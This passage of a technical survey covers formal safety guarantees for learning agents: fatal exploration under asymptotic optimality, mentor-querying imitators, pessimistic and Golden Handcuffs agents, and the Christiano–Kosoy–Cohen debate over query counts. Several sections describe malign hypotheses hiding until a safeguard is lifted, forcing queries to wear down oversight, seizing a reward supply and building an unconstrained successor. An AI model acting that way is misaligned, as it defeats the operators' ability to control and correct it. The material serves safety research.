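Some readers took Cohen to mean that the agent would certainly fail. One objected that the universe may not last long enough, and that an agent with more data would need more misleading evidence to change its mind. Cohen had meant only that the probability of failure is above zero, but the second point helps show how small that probability could be. Suppose that misleading the agent in its first year takes 1,000 particular flips, each with an independent probability of one in a billion. The probability that all of them happen is 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰. If the agent faces one such risk a year, and each year of data adds one more necessary flip, the total probability over an infinite lifetime is still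 about 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰. If the number of necessary flips never grew, an agent that ran forever would almost surely be misled eventually.

The argument rules out δ = 0 for a physical machine, but not a whole-lifetime guarantee with a tiny δ. Cohen didn't regard the value learner as unsafe, and wrote that "insanely inconvenient cosmic ray activity is a risk I'm willing to take". The argument was meant to raise the question of what designers could aim for that is stronger than safety in the limit. Ebtekar and Cohen's later theorem covers every step without a δ, but it is about an ideal agent, and a computer running that agent could still malfunction.

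One commenter proposed a PAC-type ("probably approximately correct") bound. By time T, the agent would be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, and δ would shrink as T increased. The commenter thought this was probably unachievable for general environments but possible for Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Another commenter suggested Delegative Reinforcement Learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an advisor, as a design that offers more than a guarantee in the limit.

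A PAC-type bound is more informative than a limit guarantee because it gives a specific time step. If δ is 0.001 at step one million, the designers know how long they need other protection. But the bound by itself doesn't restrict what happens before that step. An earlier catastrophe may not count as a failure if "optimal" means the best the agent can still do from its situation at that step.

### Optimality in the limit can require danger

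Much reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Commenters on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* disagreed about a similar assumption, that an agent can always get back to roughly where the best policy would have taken it. One thought this was usually impossible in the real world. Another replied that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences.

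*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that one common kind of limit guarantee requires an agent to take fatal risks in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

Let V^π(h) be the discounted future reward that an agent with policy π can expect after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

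V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1.

Both values start from the agent's present position, so past mistakes don't count against it. If the agent has destroyed itself and all its future rewards are 0, both values are 0, so the difference between them is 0 and the agent is now behaving optimally.

The main theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption). Under this assumption, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent runs in that environment, any given event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that, after some time, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to bring about E with more than negligible probability.

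If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that loses this ability "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer do anything fatal to itself. The theorem holds for every event, so E could also be the operator's death.

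One of the three wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. The child never tried it, but was bothered that the question would stay open and that not flying might mean missing a great deal. The proof uses the same idea. Suppose the agent repeatedly comes to the edge of a cliff, has jumped n times, and will never jump again. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until jump n + 1 and gives the maximum reward forever after that jump. This environment is computable if the true one is. The agent never makes the extra jump, so it has the same experiences in both environments.

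In the imagined environment, the best possible value at the edge is 1, but the agent's value stays below 1 by some margin because its experiences are those of the true environment, which has no heaven. The gap reappears whenever the agent returns to the edge, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the imagined environment. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore jump again, whatever n is, and so jumps infinitely often. The full lemma extends this from single actions to plans of any fixed length.

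If each jump is fatal with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. At one in a million per jump, half of such agents would be dead after about 693,000 jumps. More evidence doesn't remove the need to jump, because there is always another computable environment in which the next jump succeeds.

A weaker criterion requires only that the gap in value, averaged over time, go to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this criterion, and their theorem applies to dangers that remain accessible in a positive share of all steps.

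The Thompson sampling agent, which meets the weaker criterion, is an example of how this happens. It draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, then draws again. If a hypothesis predicts great rewards for jumping, its odds relative to the true hypothesis stay the same until the agent jumps, so the agent will eventually draw such a hypothesis and test it by jumping.

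### When it is sensible to stop exploring

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with an example. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to the risky action never giving 1, and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

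Never trying the risky action has an expected value of 0.5. Trying it once at the start, and continuing only if it pays, has an expected value of

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875.

So the agent should explore early on. But suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this action will never pay is now 102/103. Another try is worth at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

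which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action. An agent that stops there may miss a permanent reward of 1 that begins at step 101, and would then fail the test of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues think that stopping is reasonable, given what the criterion would otherwise demand. In this example the risk is only a lost reward, and the case for stopping is much stronger if the risky action might kill the agent.

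The conflict comes from requiring optimality in every computable environment, not from using a limit. BoMAI's theorem is also a limit result, but it shows only that the agent's world-model becomes benign, not that the agent finds the best possible policy. A mentor explores on the agent's behalf, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to try catastrophic actions.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more modest standard for agents that plan over the long term. Their agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with permanent traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

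This makes the exploration as safe as the mentor. But Mentee acts on its own beliefs the rest of the time, and its reward guarantee also holds only in the limit. It could still do something disastrous early on because a false hypothesis made that action look best.

### What a limit proof still rules out

Without a limit guarantee, an agent may become more dangerous as it learns. A reward maximiser that discovers how to seize its reward supply has more reason to do so as its knowledge improves, and further learning doesn't fix the problem. If its assumptions hold, the Eventual Benignity theorem rules out this kind of permanent failure for BoMAI, with a probability that the designers can make as close to 1 as they like. If each bad episode does only limited harm, the total harm is then finite, although the theorem doesn't give its size.

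A limit proof may also be a step towards a better proof. The BoMAI paper calls its result "meaningful theoretical progress" towards an agent that is benign for its whole lifetime, and Dai agreed despite the objection about single disasters. Ville's inequality gives this view some support because it extends the paper's memory lemma to every episode with a stated probability. The extended lemma still does not cover the period before the model is accurate.

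Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defends work on the low-stakes problem in a similar way. That problem is no harder than the full one, so anyone who gets stuck on it would have got stuck on the full problem too, and solving it would be progress. Handling catastrophes is a separate problem, which he thinks is harder even to define.

A limit guarantee might also be useful alongside a temporary safeguard. Suppose the designers can make every mistake harmless until step T. The probability of a bad step after T falls to at most δ as T grows, so a long enough period of protection would work. The theorem doesn't specify how long, however. The protection also must not change what the agent later learns, as extra mentor episodes would for BoMAI.

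Removing the safeguard creates a further difficulty because the removal is an event in the agent's environment. A malign hypothesis can predict everything correctly while the safeguard makes mistakes harmless, then make its first false prediction just after the safeguard is removed. If the designers wait longer before removing it, t₀ may come later too.

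## Imitation that asks for help: the harm bound and the number of questions

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that keeps many models of its mentor, acts alone when they agree, and lets the mentor act when they don't. This safeguard is permanent, but the agent uses it less and less often. If the true model is among them, a malign model can't deviate from it without causing a disagreement, in which case the mentor acts instead.

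The agent only tries to act as the mentor would and has no reward to maximise. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment restarts after each episode. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow no restarts, and they let both the environment and the mentor behave randomly and change over time.

### The algorithm

Each hypothesis is a policy that the mentor might be following. The prior gives a positive weight to each policy in a countable class, and w is the weight on the mentor's actual policy. At each step, the imitator does the following:

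1. It ranks the policies by current weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The policies it keeps are the top set.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it queries the mentor, who chooses the action.
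4. If the mentor chose, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its own actions carry no information about the mentor, so they leave the weights unchanged.

For example, suppose the mentor handles email, and four models of the mentor have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With α = 0.1, the first three are in the top set. The fourth is not, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total. For a certain message, the first model assigns 70% to replying and 30% to forwarding. The second assigns 60% and 40%. The third assigns 60% to replying, 20% to forwarding and 20% to deleting. The lowest values are 60% for replying, 20% for forwarding and 0 for deleting, so the imitator queries the mentor with the remaining 20% probability.

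If the third model instead assigned probability 1 to the mentor deleting the message, every lowest value would be 0 and the imitator would be certain to ask. An imitator that sampled from the mixture would have at least a 15% chance of deleting the message.

### Why one true model is enough

The guarantee that holds from the first step is

P(for all t, the mentor's policy is in the top set at step t) ≥ 1 − α/w.

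By Ville's inequality, the weight on the truth stays above α at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the truth is in the top set, because the combined weight in the test can't exceed 1. For a failure probability of 1%, the designers need α = 0.01w.

While the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action can't be higher than the mentor's own probability for it. The imitator therefore never takes an action to which the mentor gives zero probability. With probability at least 1 − α/w, this holds for the imitator's whole lifetime.

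Averaging the models' probabilities gives no such protection, because a malign model then has influence in proportion to its weight. When the lowest probability is used instead, a harmful action gets probability zero if the true model assigns it zero, even if a million malign models all predict that action.

In the earlier example with one true and 32 malign hypotheses of equal weight, any α up to 1/33 keeps all 33 in the top set. Each time a malign hypothesis deviates, the imitator queries the mentor, and the answer eliminates that hypothesis. The imitator therefore never deviates, and it makes 32 queries if the malign hypotheses deviate one at a time, or one query if they all deviate together. In either case, a predictor that sampled from the mixture had a 3% chance of never deviating.

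A larger α can remove this protection completely. With α = 0.1, the top set has room for only ten of the 33 equally weighted hypotheses. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, the true one has a 70% chance of being left out. If it is left out and all 32 malign hypotheses make the same false prediction, the ten in the top set agree, and the imitator does the harmful thing without asking.

So the guarantee holds only if the mentor's policy is in the class and α is well below w. Cohen and colleagues call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results. The designers have to estimate w without knowing the mentor's policy, and no computer model will match a real person exactly.

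### Harm that the mentor might also cause

The imitator is less faithful when the mentor has a small chance of doing something harmful. Suppose the mentor takes a safe action with probability 99% and a risky one with probability 1%. Another model in the top set assigns 50% to the safe action, 1% to the risky one and 49% to a third. The imitator then takes the safe action with probability 50%, takes the risky one with probability 1%, and asks the mentor for help with probability 49%. When asked, the mentor may also take the risky action, so the total probability of the risky action is 1% + 0.49 × 1%, or 1.49%.

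If the true policy is in the top set, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the mentor. The factors of 1 + θ can multiply over many steps. They don't arise if every model is deterministic, because then either all the models in the top set agree on what the mentor would do, or the mentor acts. The imitator's behaviour is therefore identical to the mentor's.

For the general case, let B be a bad event within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the mentor acted throughout. Let A be the number of possible actions, and define

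s = A · (24/w + 12) / α³ and x = t² · s / (27p).

The harm bound is then

P(B happens and the true policy is always in the top set) ≤ t² · s / (ln x − 3 · ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³.

A bound on the total probability of B under the imitator must also include a term of at most α/w, for the case in which the true policy leaves the top set. The theorem also requires "fairness", meaning that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to whether the imitator or the mentor chose an earlier action. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a user taking an action and an AI taking it are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

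The right-hand side goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a 20-bit mentor policy, α = 0.01w and t = 1,000, s is about 5.8 × 10³¹, and p would have to be below about 10 to the minus 7.8 trillion to bring the bound down to 1%. A cruder argument gives a much stronger bound here. Each step's factor 1 + θ is at most 2, so the event's probability is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · p, and a p of about 10⁻³⁰³ is enough. With these values, the published bound becomes stronger than the cruder one only after more than 10³⁴ steps.

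Neither bound helps against a disaster that the mentor would cause with probability one in a million. In practice, the strong protection is against things the mentor would never do. An unusual advantage of the theorem is that it sets no limit on how bad B can be. Cohen and colleagues note that earlier work on imitation assumed a bounded loss, whereas an event whose probability people keep at one in a billion may be far worse than one they allow at 1%.

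The same property solves a problem in the 2024 work on reward-seeking agents that have to stay close to an imitator. Cohen and colleagues replace the Bayesian mixture with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives each action. Since these probabilities are no higher than the mentor's, any policy within b nats of the cautious imitator is also within b nats of the mentor. The optimiser can no longer exploit an action just because the imitator's uncertainty left it possible. But when the models disagree widely, there may be no policy within b nats, so the agent must be allowed to stop and ask for help. The constraint could also keep the agent from doing much better than people.

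### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly faithful and useless. The theorem that excludes this is

expected value of θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … ≤ A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where θₜ is the probability of a query at step t. The right-hand side is s again.

The proof first shows that a mixture of the n heaviest models has a total squared prediction error of at most 6/w + 3, for any n. Any single model is the difference between two such mixtures, one with it and one without it, so its errors are at most about 1/α times theirs. Squaring gives 1/α², and the number of models in the top set contributes another factor of 1/α. This bounds the total squared disagreement at steps where the imitator sees the mentor's action. It sees the action only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, so the square becomes a cube.

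Like BoMAI's bound on squared probabilities, this one allows infinitely many queries in total. It implies that the expected number of queries in the first T steps is at most (s · T²)^(1/3), so the share of steps with a query goes to zero. However, (s · T²)^(1/3) is below T only when T is greater than s. For the 20-bit mentor above, the theorem therefore allows a query at every step for the first 5.8 × 10³¹ steps.

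Because α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest letting the mentor act for the first N steps, after which the weight on the truth would usually be much higher.

Their simulation needed far fewer queries than the theorem allows. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom wants a particular random mix of four features, such as a Michelin star. A client leaves once the record gives strong evidence that somebody is using the wrong mix. The imitator starts with 531,441 models of the agent and has α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients make requests at three-eighths of the steps on average, so it asked for help with about 4% of requests. If the models had equal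 prior weights, the theorem's cap on the sum of cubes would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The simulation shows that the worst case can be very far from a typical case. But none of the half-million models was malign, so the simulation doesn't measure how many queries malign models could force.

### Christiano's hard case

Cohen announced the result in 2021 in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Paul Christiano replied with a case in which any safe learner would need very many queries, even with a deterministic mentor.

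A learner has N hypotheses, one of them true, and faces N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, the same catastrophic action is correct according to all the false hypotheses. On every other decision, only one false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, and according to it the correct action is catastrophic. The learner therefore always sees one hypothesis disagreeing with the others. That hypothesis is usually false, but on one decision it is the true one, so a learner that must avoid every mistake has to ask for help each time.

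Following the majority worked well against scattered deviations, but it leads to catastrophe here. With equal weights, N is 1/w, so the number of queries grows with 1/w instead of its logarithm. Christiano thought that w for a real person was probably below 2 to the minus 10¹⁴. Cohen noted that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, because each answer eliminates some false hypotheses, but accepted that the number of queries was "certainly no better than that". Cohen's proven bound was worse.

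Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + c of the mentor's, and thought the number must be at least proportional to 1/c. Cohen believed the algorithm could achieve such a bound, but had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the published bound was weaker because of the proof rather than the algorithm.

### The odds of malign to correct models

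Cohen's main answer, as for MAP errors, was that most wrong models fail early, and that the important quantity after that is the ratio of the weight on malign models to the weight on the correct one. Cohen thought it would not be very bad if the number of queries grew in proportion to that ratio, plus the logarithm of 1/w.

Cohen also expected many malign models to deviate at the same time, because some moments are much better for doing harm than others. One query would then eliminate them all. Christiano replied that a competent malign model would avoid a moment chosen by many others if the mentor was almost certain to intervene then. He argued that if a billion such models exist and the operators will answer only a billion questions, the operators should expect to lose at least as much as they would from the billionth-best opportunity for harm.

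Cohen answered that the models deviate first, which triggers the query. If the true model is in the top set, a malign model can't deviate without triggering one. Malign models could succeed only by causing so many queries that the operators raised α. A model that deviates early to help with this is eliminated and gains nothing, so Cohen doubted that any would do it. Evan Hubinger suggested in the same thread that the models might coordinate. Cohen replied that they can't interact, and that a model that didn't deviate early would benefit just as much from the others doing so.

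The safety guarantee holds whoever is right about this, because a correctly chosen α protects against both scattered and simultaneous deviations. The disagreement affects only the number of queries. That number could also be large without strategic behaviour by the models, if their goals differ and happen to favour deviating on different dates.

Cohen noticed another reason for optimism, which is that a single malign model with n times the weight of the correct model takes one query to stop, not n. Christiano answered that if a malign model is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ malign models that are also shorter, because spare bits can be added to the first. But if the spare bits do nothing, all these models deviate together and one query removes them. They require separate queries only if the added bits change when the model deviates. A hundred bits can specify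 2¹⁰⁰ different dates, so Christiano's worry still applies in that case.

### Kosoy's count

Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes the role of this ratio explicit. It assumes two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses, and it has two parameters:

- **δ** is a known lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with less weight than this at the start.
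- **ε** is a known upper bound on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses.

Let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict action 0, and p₁ the total for action 1. The algorithm takes action 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It takes action 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0. Otherwise it asks for help.

A lead of more than ε means that action 0 would still win if one removed every malign hypothesis. So the malign hypotheses can cause a query but can't change the action. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the weight. This can happen about log(1/ε) times. After that, the surviving weight is around ε, and each query eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ. The total is therefore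 roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If a million hypotheses have equal weight and 32 of them are malign, then δ is one in a million and ε is 32 in a million. The first term is about 15 and the second is 32, so around 47 queries are enough, up to a constant factor. A method that had to guard against every false hypothesis separately might need a million queries. In the 33-hypothesis example, almost all the weight is malign, so the first term is close to zero and the second is again 32.

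The saving comes from also assuming that a predictor is safe if it uses only hypotheses that aren't malign. Kosoy had earlier noted a problem with a similar assumption: a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. Cohen's algorithm doesn't need this assumption, because it never takes an action that the true model rules out.

### How large is ε/δ?

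Christiano agreed that Kosoy's scheme settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic people. For people who act randomly, he expected a bound of order (ε/δ)², because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious deviation. But he gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A mentor who answered a billion queries a second would need about 40 trillion years to answer 2¹⁰⁰ queries.

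His reason was that the models might be a trillion bits long, so it wouldn't be surprising if the correct one took 100 bits more than an effective malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. Cohen's best guess was again that the correct model is shorter, since it leaves out the betrayal. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

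Kosoy first replied to the 2¹⁰⁰ worry with a dilemma. If the laws of our universe don't become much simpler to describe inside a malign simulation, then ε/δ shouldn't be large. If they do, we are almost certainly in such a simulation already and have bigger problems than AI risk. Christiano objected to the second half. He argued that even if the shortest program that predicts well works by reasoning about which parts of reality matter, that is no reason to believe that reality works this way.

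Kosoy later marked the dilemma as wrong. A hypothesis has to specify both the laws of physics and where in its universe the agent's data come from. Simulated beings who are looking for an important decision to influence have a reason to pick out exactly the agent's situation, so a hypothesis containing them can specify the location in far fewer bits. Cohen and Hutter dispute this reduction in their 2025 rebuttal, because a hypothesis without any beings could favour the same situations directly.

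Kosoy proposed to remove the advantage with a new prior, which would draw the laws of physics from the universal prior and then draw a large random machine to translate the physics into observations. Every hypothesis would get a generous allowance of bits for specifying the location, so a malign one would gain little by saving bits there. Christiano found this approach frightening, because a prior can have other faults, such as a poor choice of programming language, and an attacker needs only one. Kosoy answered that many faults would not help an attacker, because beings who evolved in the universes that a faulty prior favours would tend to share the fault and so aim at the wrong targets. Kosoy and Christiano did not agree on a value for the ratio, which almost entirely determines the number of queries.

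Christiano also raised two practical problems. Training a neural network resembles a search for a single MAP hypothesis, so running ε/δ hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for each decision by ε/δ. And many AI systems might stop to ask for help at the same moment, when waiting is itself dangerous. Kosoy hoped that efficient methods could track several plausible hypotheses, for example by training a population of networks. Hubinger warned that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they might all be wrong together. Cohen and colleagues are also reluctant to recommend such a population where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis.

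### When the mentor is too hard to learn

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that some assumption about the mentor is unavoidable. In their model, an agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and its score is the product of these payoffs. In place of the prior, they assume that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even under this assumption, if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, there are mentors who never cause a catastrophe but whose imitator is almost certain to cause one.

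The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with an independently chosen correct action, so a query in one section gives no information about the others. Each wrong action does little harm, because situations near the edge of a section resemble those in the next, but there are very many wrong actions.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and a wrong action has an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps gets answers for at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest, and about half of those guesses are wrong, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about one in 77,000.

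This doesn't contradict the theorem on query probabilities. The construction allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different mentors, so any prior must give at least one of them a weight w of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ or less. With a weight that small, the theorem's cap on the sum of cubed query probabilities is high enough to allow a query at each of the million steps.

Plaut and colleagues also show that the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a query can both go to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for ordinary online learning. Their algorithm uses a standard learning method but asks the mentor for help whenever a situation is too far from those in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action. If n numbers describe each situation, the share of steps with a query over T steps falls roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 3% of a billion steps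 when n is 1, and 61% when n is 10.

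## Agents that avoid unprecedented events

An imitator that asks for help stays close to its mentor, so it probably won't do much better than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that might do better because it maximises reward. If a simple enough program can recognise an event, the designers can make the probability that the agent is never the first to cause it as close to 1 as they like. So if the mentor would never cause a catastrophe that such a program can recognise, the agent probably won't either, even if nobody has told it which outcomes are harmful.

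### Planning for the worst case

The agent selects its world-models in order of current weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number just below 1. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any selected model predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score.

Suppose a familiar job pays 0.6 according to every model. A new scheme pays 0.9 according to a model with 97% of the weight, and 0 according to a model with the other 3%. An agent that averages its models expects about 0.87 from the scheme and chooses it. A pessimist with β = 0.95 also chooses the scheme, because it keeps only the first model. With β = 0.98, the pessimist keeps both models, so the scheme's worst case is 0 and the pessimist chooses the familiar job.

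The mentor takes over in two situations. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0. The designers keep all real rewards above some positive number, which ensures that this second case occurs only finitely often.

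Pessimism also offers a different answer to the stored-reward problem, which BoMAI's designers tried to solve with a memory penalty. Cohen and Hutter imagine two hypotheses, one in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and one in which it depends on the number somebody enters at a keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both has no reason to seize the keyboard, because the first hypothesis predicts that doing so would leave the operators dissatisfied and the reward low. When β is 0.95, the hypotheses the agent leaves out hold less than 5% of the weight in total, so it keeps any hypothesis that holds at least 5% by itself. Michael Cohen (2020), in a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, expects this informal argument to work at much lower values of β than the main theorem requires.

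### Why the agent respects precedent

In the theorem, an event E is a set of histories that each end in an action. The guarantee is

P(for all t, if E has not happened before step t, the agent does not cause it at step t) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w),

where w is the prior weight on the true world-model, μ. The mentor may still cause E.

The proof uses a copy of μ that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The number c_E is the copy's prior weight divided by that of μ. Under a universal prior, c_E is roughly 2^-K(E), where K(E) is the number of bits needed to describe the event. Until E happens, no data can change the ratio between the two weights. Malign hypotheses benefit from the same feature of Bayes' rule, but here it preserves the agent's reason to avoid E.

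While the copy has more than 1 − β of the weight, the agent must keep it, so any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it, and if no plan does, the mentor acts. A malign hypothesis can't make E look attractive, because adding a model can't raise a plan's worst-case value.

The argument fails only if bad luck drives the weight on μ down to (1 − β)/c_E, and the same reasoning as in Ville's inequality limits the probability of that. The same bad luck would affect all events together, so a single failure probability covers every event at least as simple as a chosen limit. The designers therefore don't need to know which of those events are dangerous.

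If the true model takes 20 bits to describe, the event takes 30, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, 1 − β has to be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the mentor acts first, as with the imitator, and the weight on the true model reaches one half before the agent takes over, 1 − β can be about 5 × 10⁻¹².

The doomed copy also has to be among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter let the designers restrict the hypotheses to those a computer can run within certain time and memory limits. The copy has to check for E at every step, so each check may use only about 1/t of the time available for the first t steps. The theorem doesn't cover events that take longer to recognise.

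### Performance in the limit

The precedent theorem's guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, but Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit. With probability 1, the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, to within any margin, and the probability of a query goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either result and know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general.

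The early risk is therefore that the agent does very little on its own. Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than people. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah compares pessimism to impact measures, which penalise an agent for large effects on the world. Shah doubts that any method ignoring human values can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

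Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would be useful. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit such patterns. But in the 30-bit example, β is only about one part in 200 billion below 1, even after the mentor's opening period. People probably miss far fewer patterns that are that certain.

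### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 design, Golden Handcuffs, averages over its hypotheses instead of planning for the worst case. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes worlds in which the reward can fall to −L, for a very large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has much to lose from anything new. At each step it calculates the value of its best plan as a discounted average of expected rewards. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor acts. Otherwise control goes to the optimiser, the part of the agent that maximises reward, except during periods of mentor control that begin at random.

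Let p be the probability the agent gives to receiving −L at every step from now on. The value of its best plan is then at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) · p,

which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). Suppose an event takes 30 bits to describe and has just happened for the first time. Ignoring a fixed overhead, the hypotheses in which this event brings permanent punishment have at least 2⁻³⁰ of the weight. An L of 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, is therefore enough to bring in the mentor. With an L of only a million, this part of the prior would lower the value by about 0.001, and the optimiser might carry on.

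The optimiser applies the same calculation to each action before taking it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is the same constant for all events, the optimiser never causes E until a mentor has done so.

This result has no failure probability because it doesn't depend on the true hypothesis keeping its weight. In effect, every hypothesis has a doomed copy. Whichever hypotheses the data favour, their copies keep at least a fixed share of the total weight. The safety proof doesn't require the true world to be among the hypotheses, although the performance proof does. The 2024 theorem by Cohen and colleagues uses similar copies, but there they give the optimiser more freedom, while here they take control away from it.

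Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts exactly at the present point. A situation is novel if a short program can pick it out. Such a program might halt at the first explosion or at step one million. Every early step has a short program of this kind.

This has a useful consequence for the period before the agent has learned much. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the optimiser can cause the n-th occurrence of an event only if

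n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C).

Let E be the trivial event that a step takes place, so that step t is its t-th occurrence. If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, an L of 2³¹ keeps the optimiser from acting for about the first 4.4 million steps. The mentors handle all of these steps, and the designers don't have to choose a handover date.

### How much the mentors have to do

The expected number of steps at which the safety rule calls a mentor is at most

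L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each reward relative to the one before. With L = 2³¹, γ = 0.99 and a 100-bit truth, this is about 1.5 × 10¹³ steps. At one step per second, that many steps would take about 470,000 years.

Like a total-error bound, this cap doesn't limit how late the last of these steps can come. To illustrate how novelty becomes rarer, Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month.

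The random periods of mentor control add to this work. Their expected total over the first T steps is at most T^(2/3) · ln T / (4(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 52% of the first billion steps and 7% of the first trillion.

The regret bound limits the sum of the squared shortfalls in value against the best mentor. It is of order T^(2/3 + ε), but its constants grow with the square of L. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can never exceed T, and the bound gives no information about performance until it falls below T. With one mentor and the same numbers as before, that takes about 2 × 10⁶³ steps. Each extra bit of event complexity doubles the L that the designers need and multiplies this waiting time by about 64.

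Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly, and versions with time limits would still be very slow. The agent also avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so it can't reach an outcome that requires performing better than any mentor can. It might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop it. The guarantee applies to a catastrophe only if the mentors never cause it, even when they take over a situation that the optimiser has created.

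### When the mentor takes the last step

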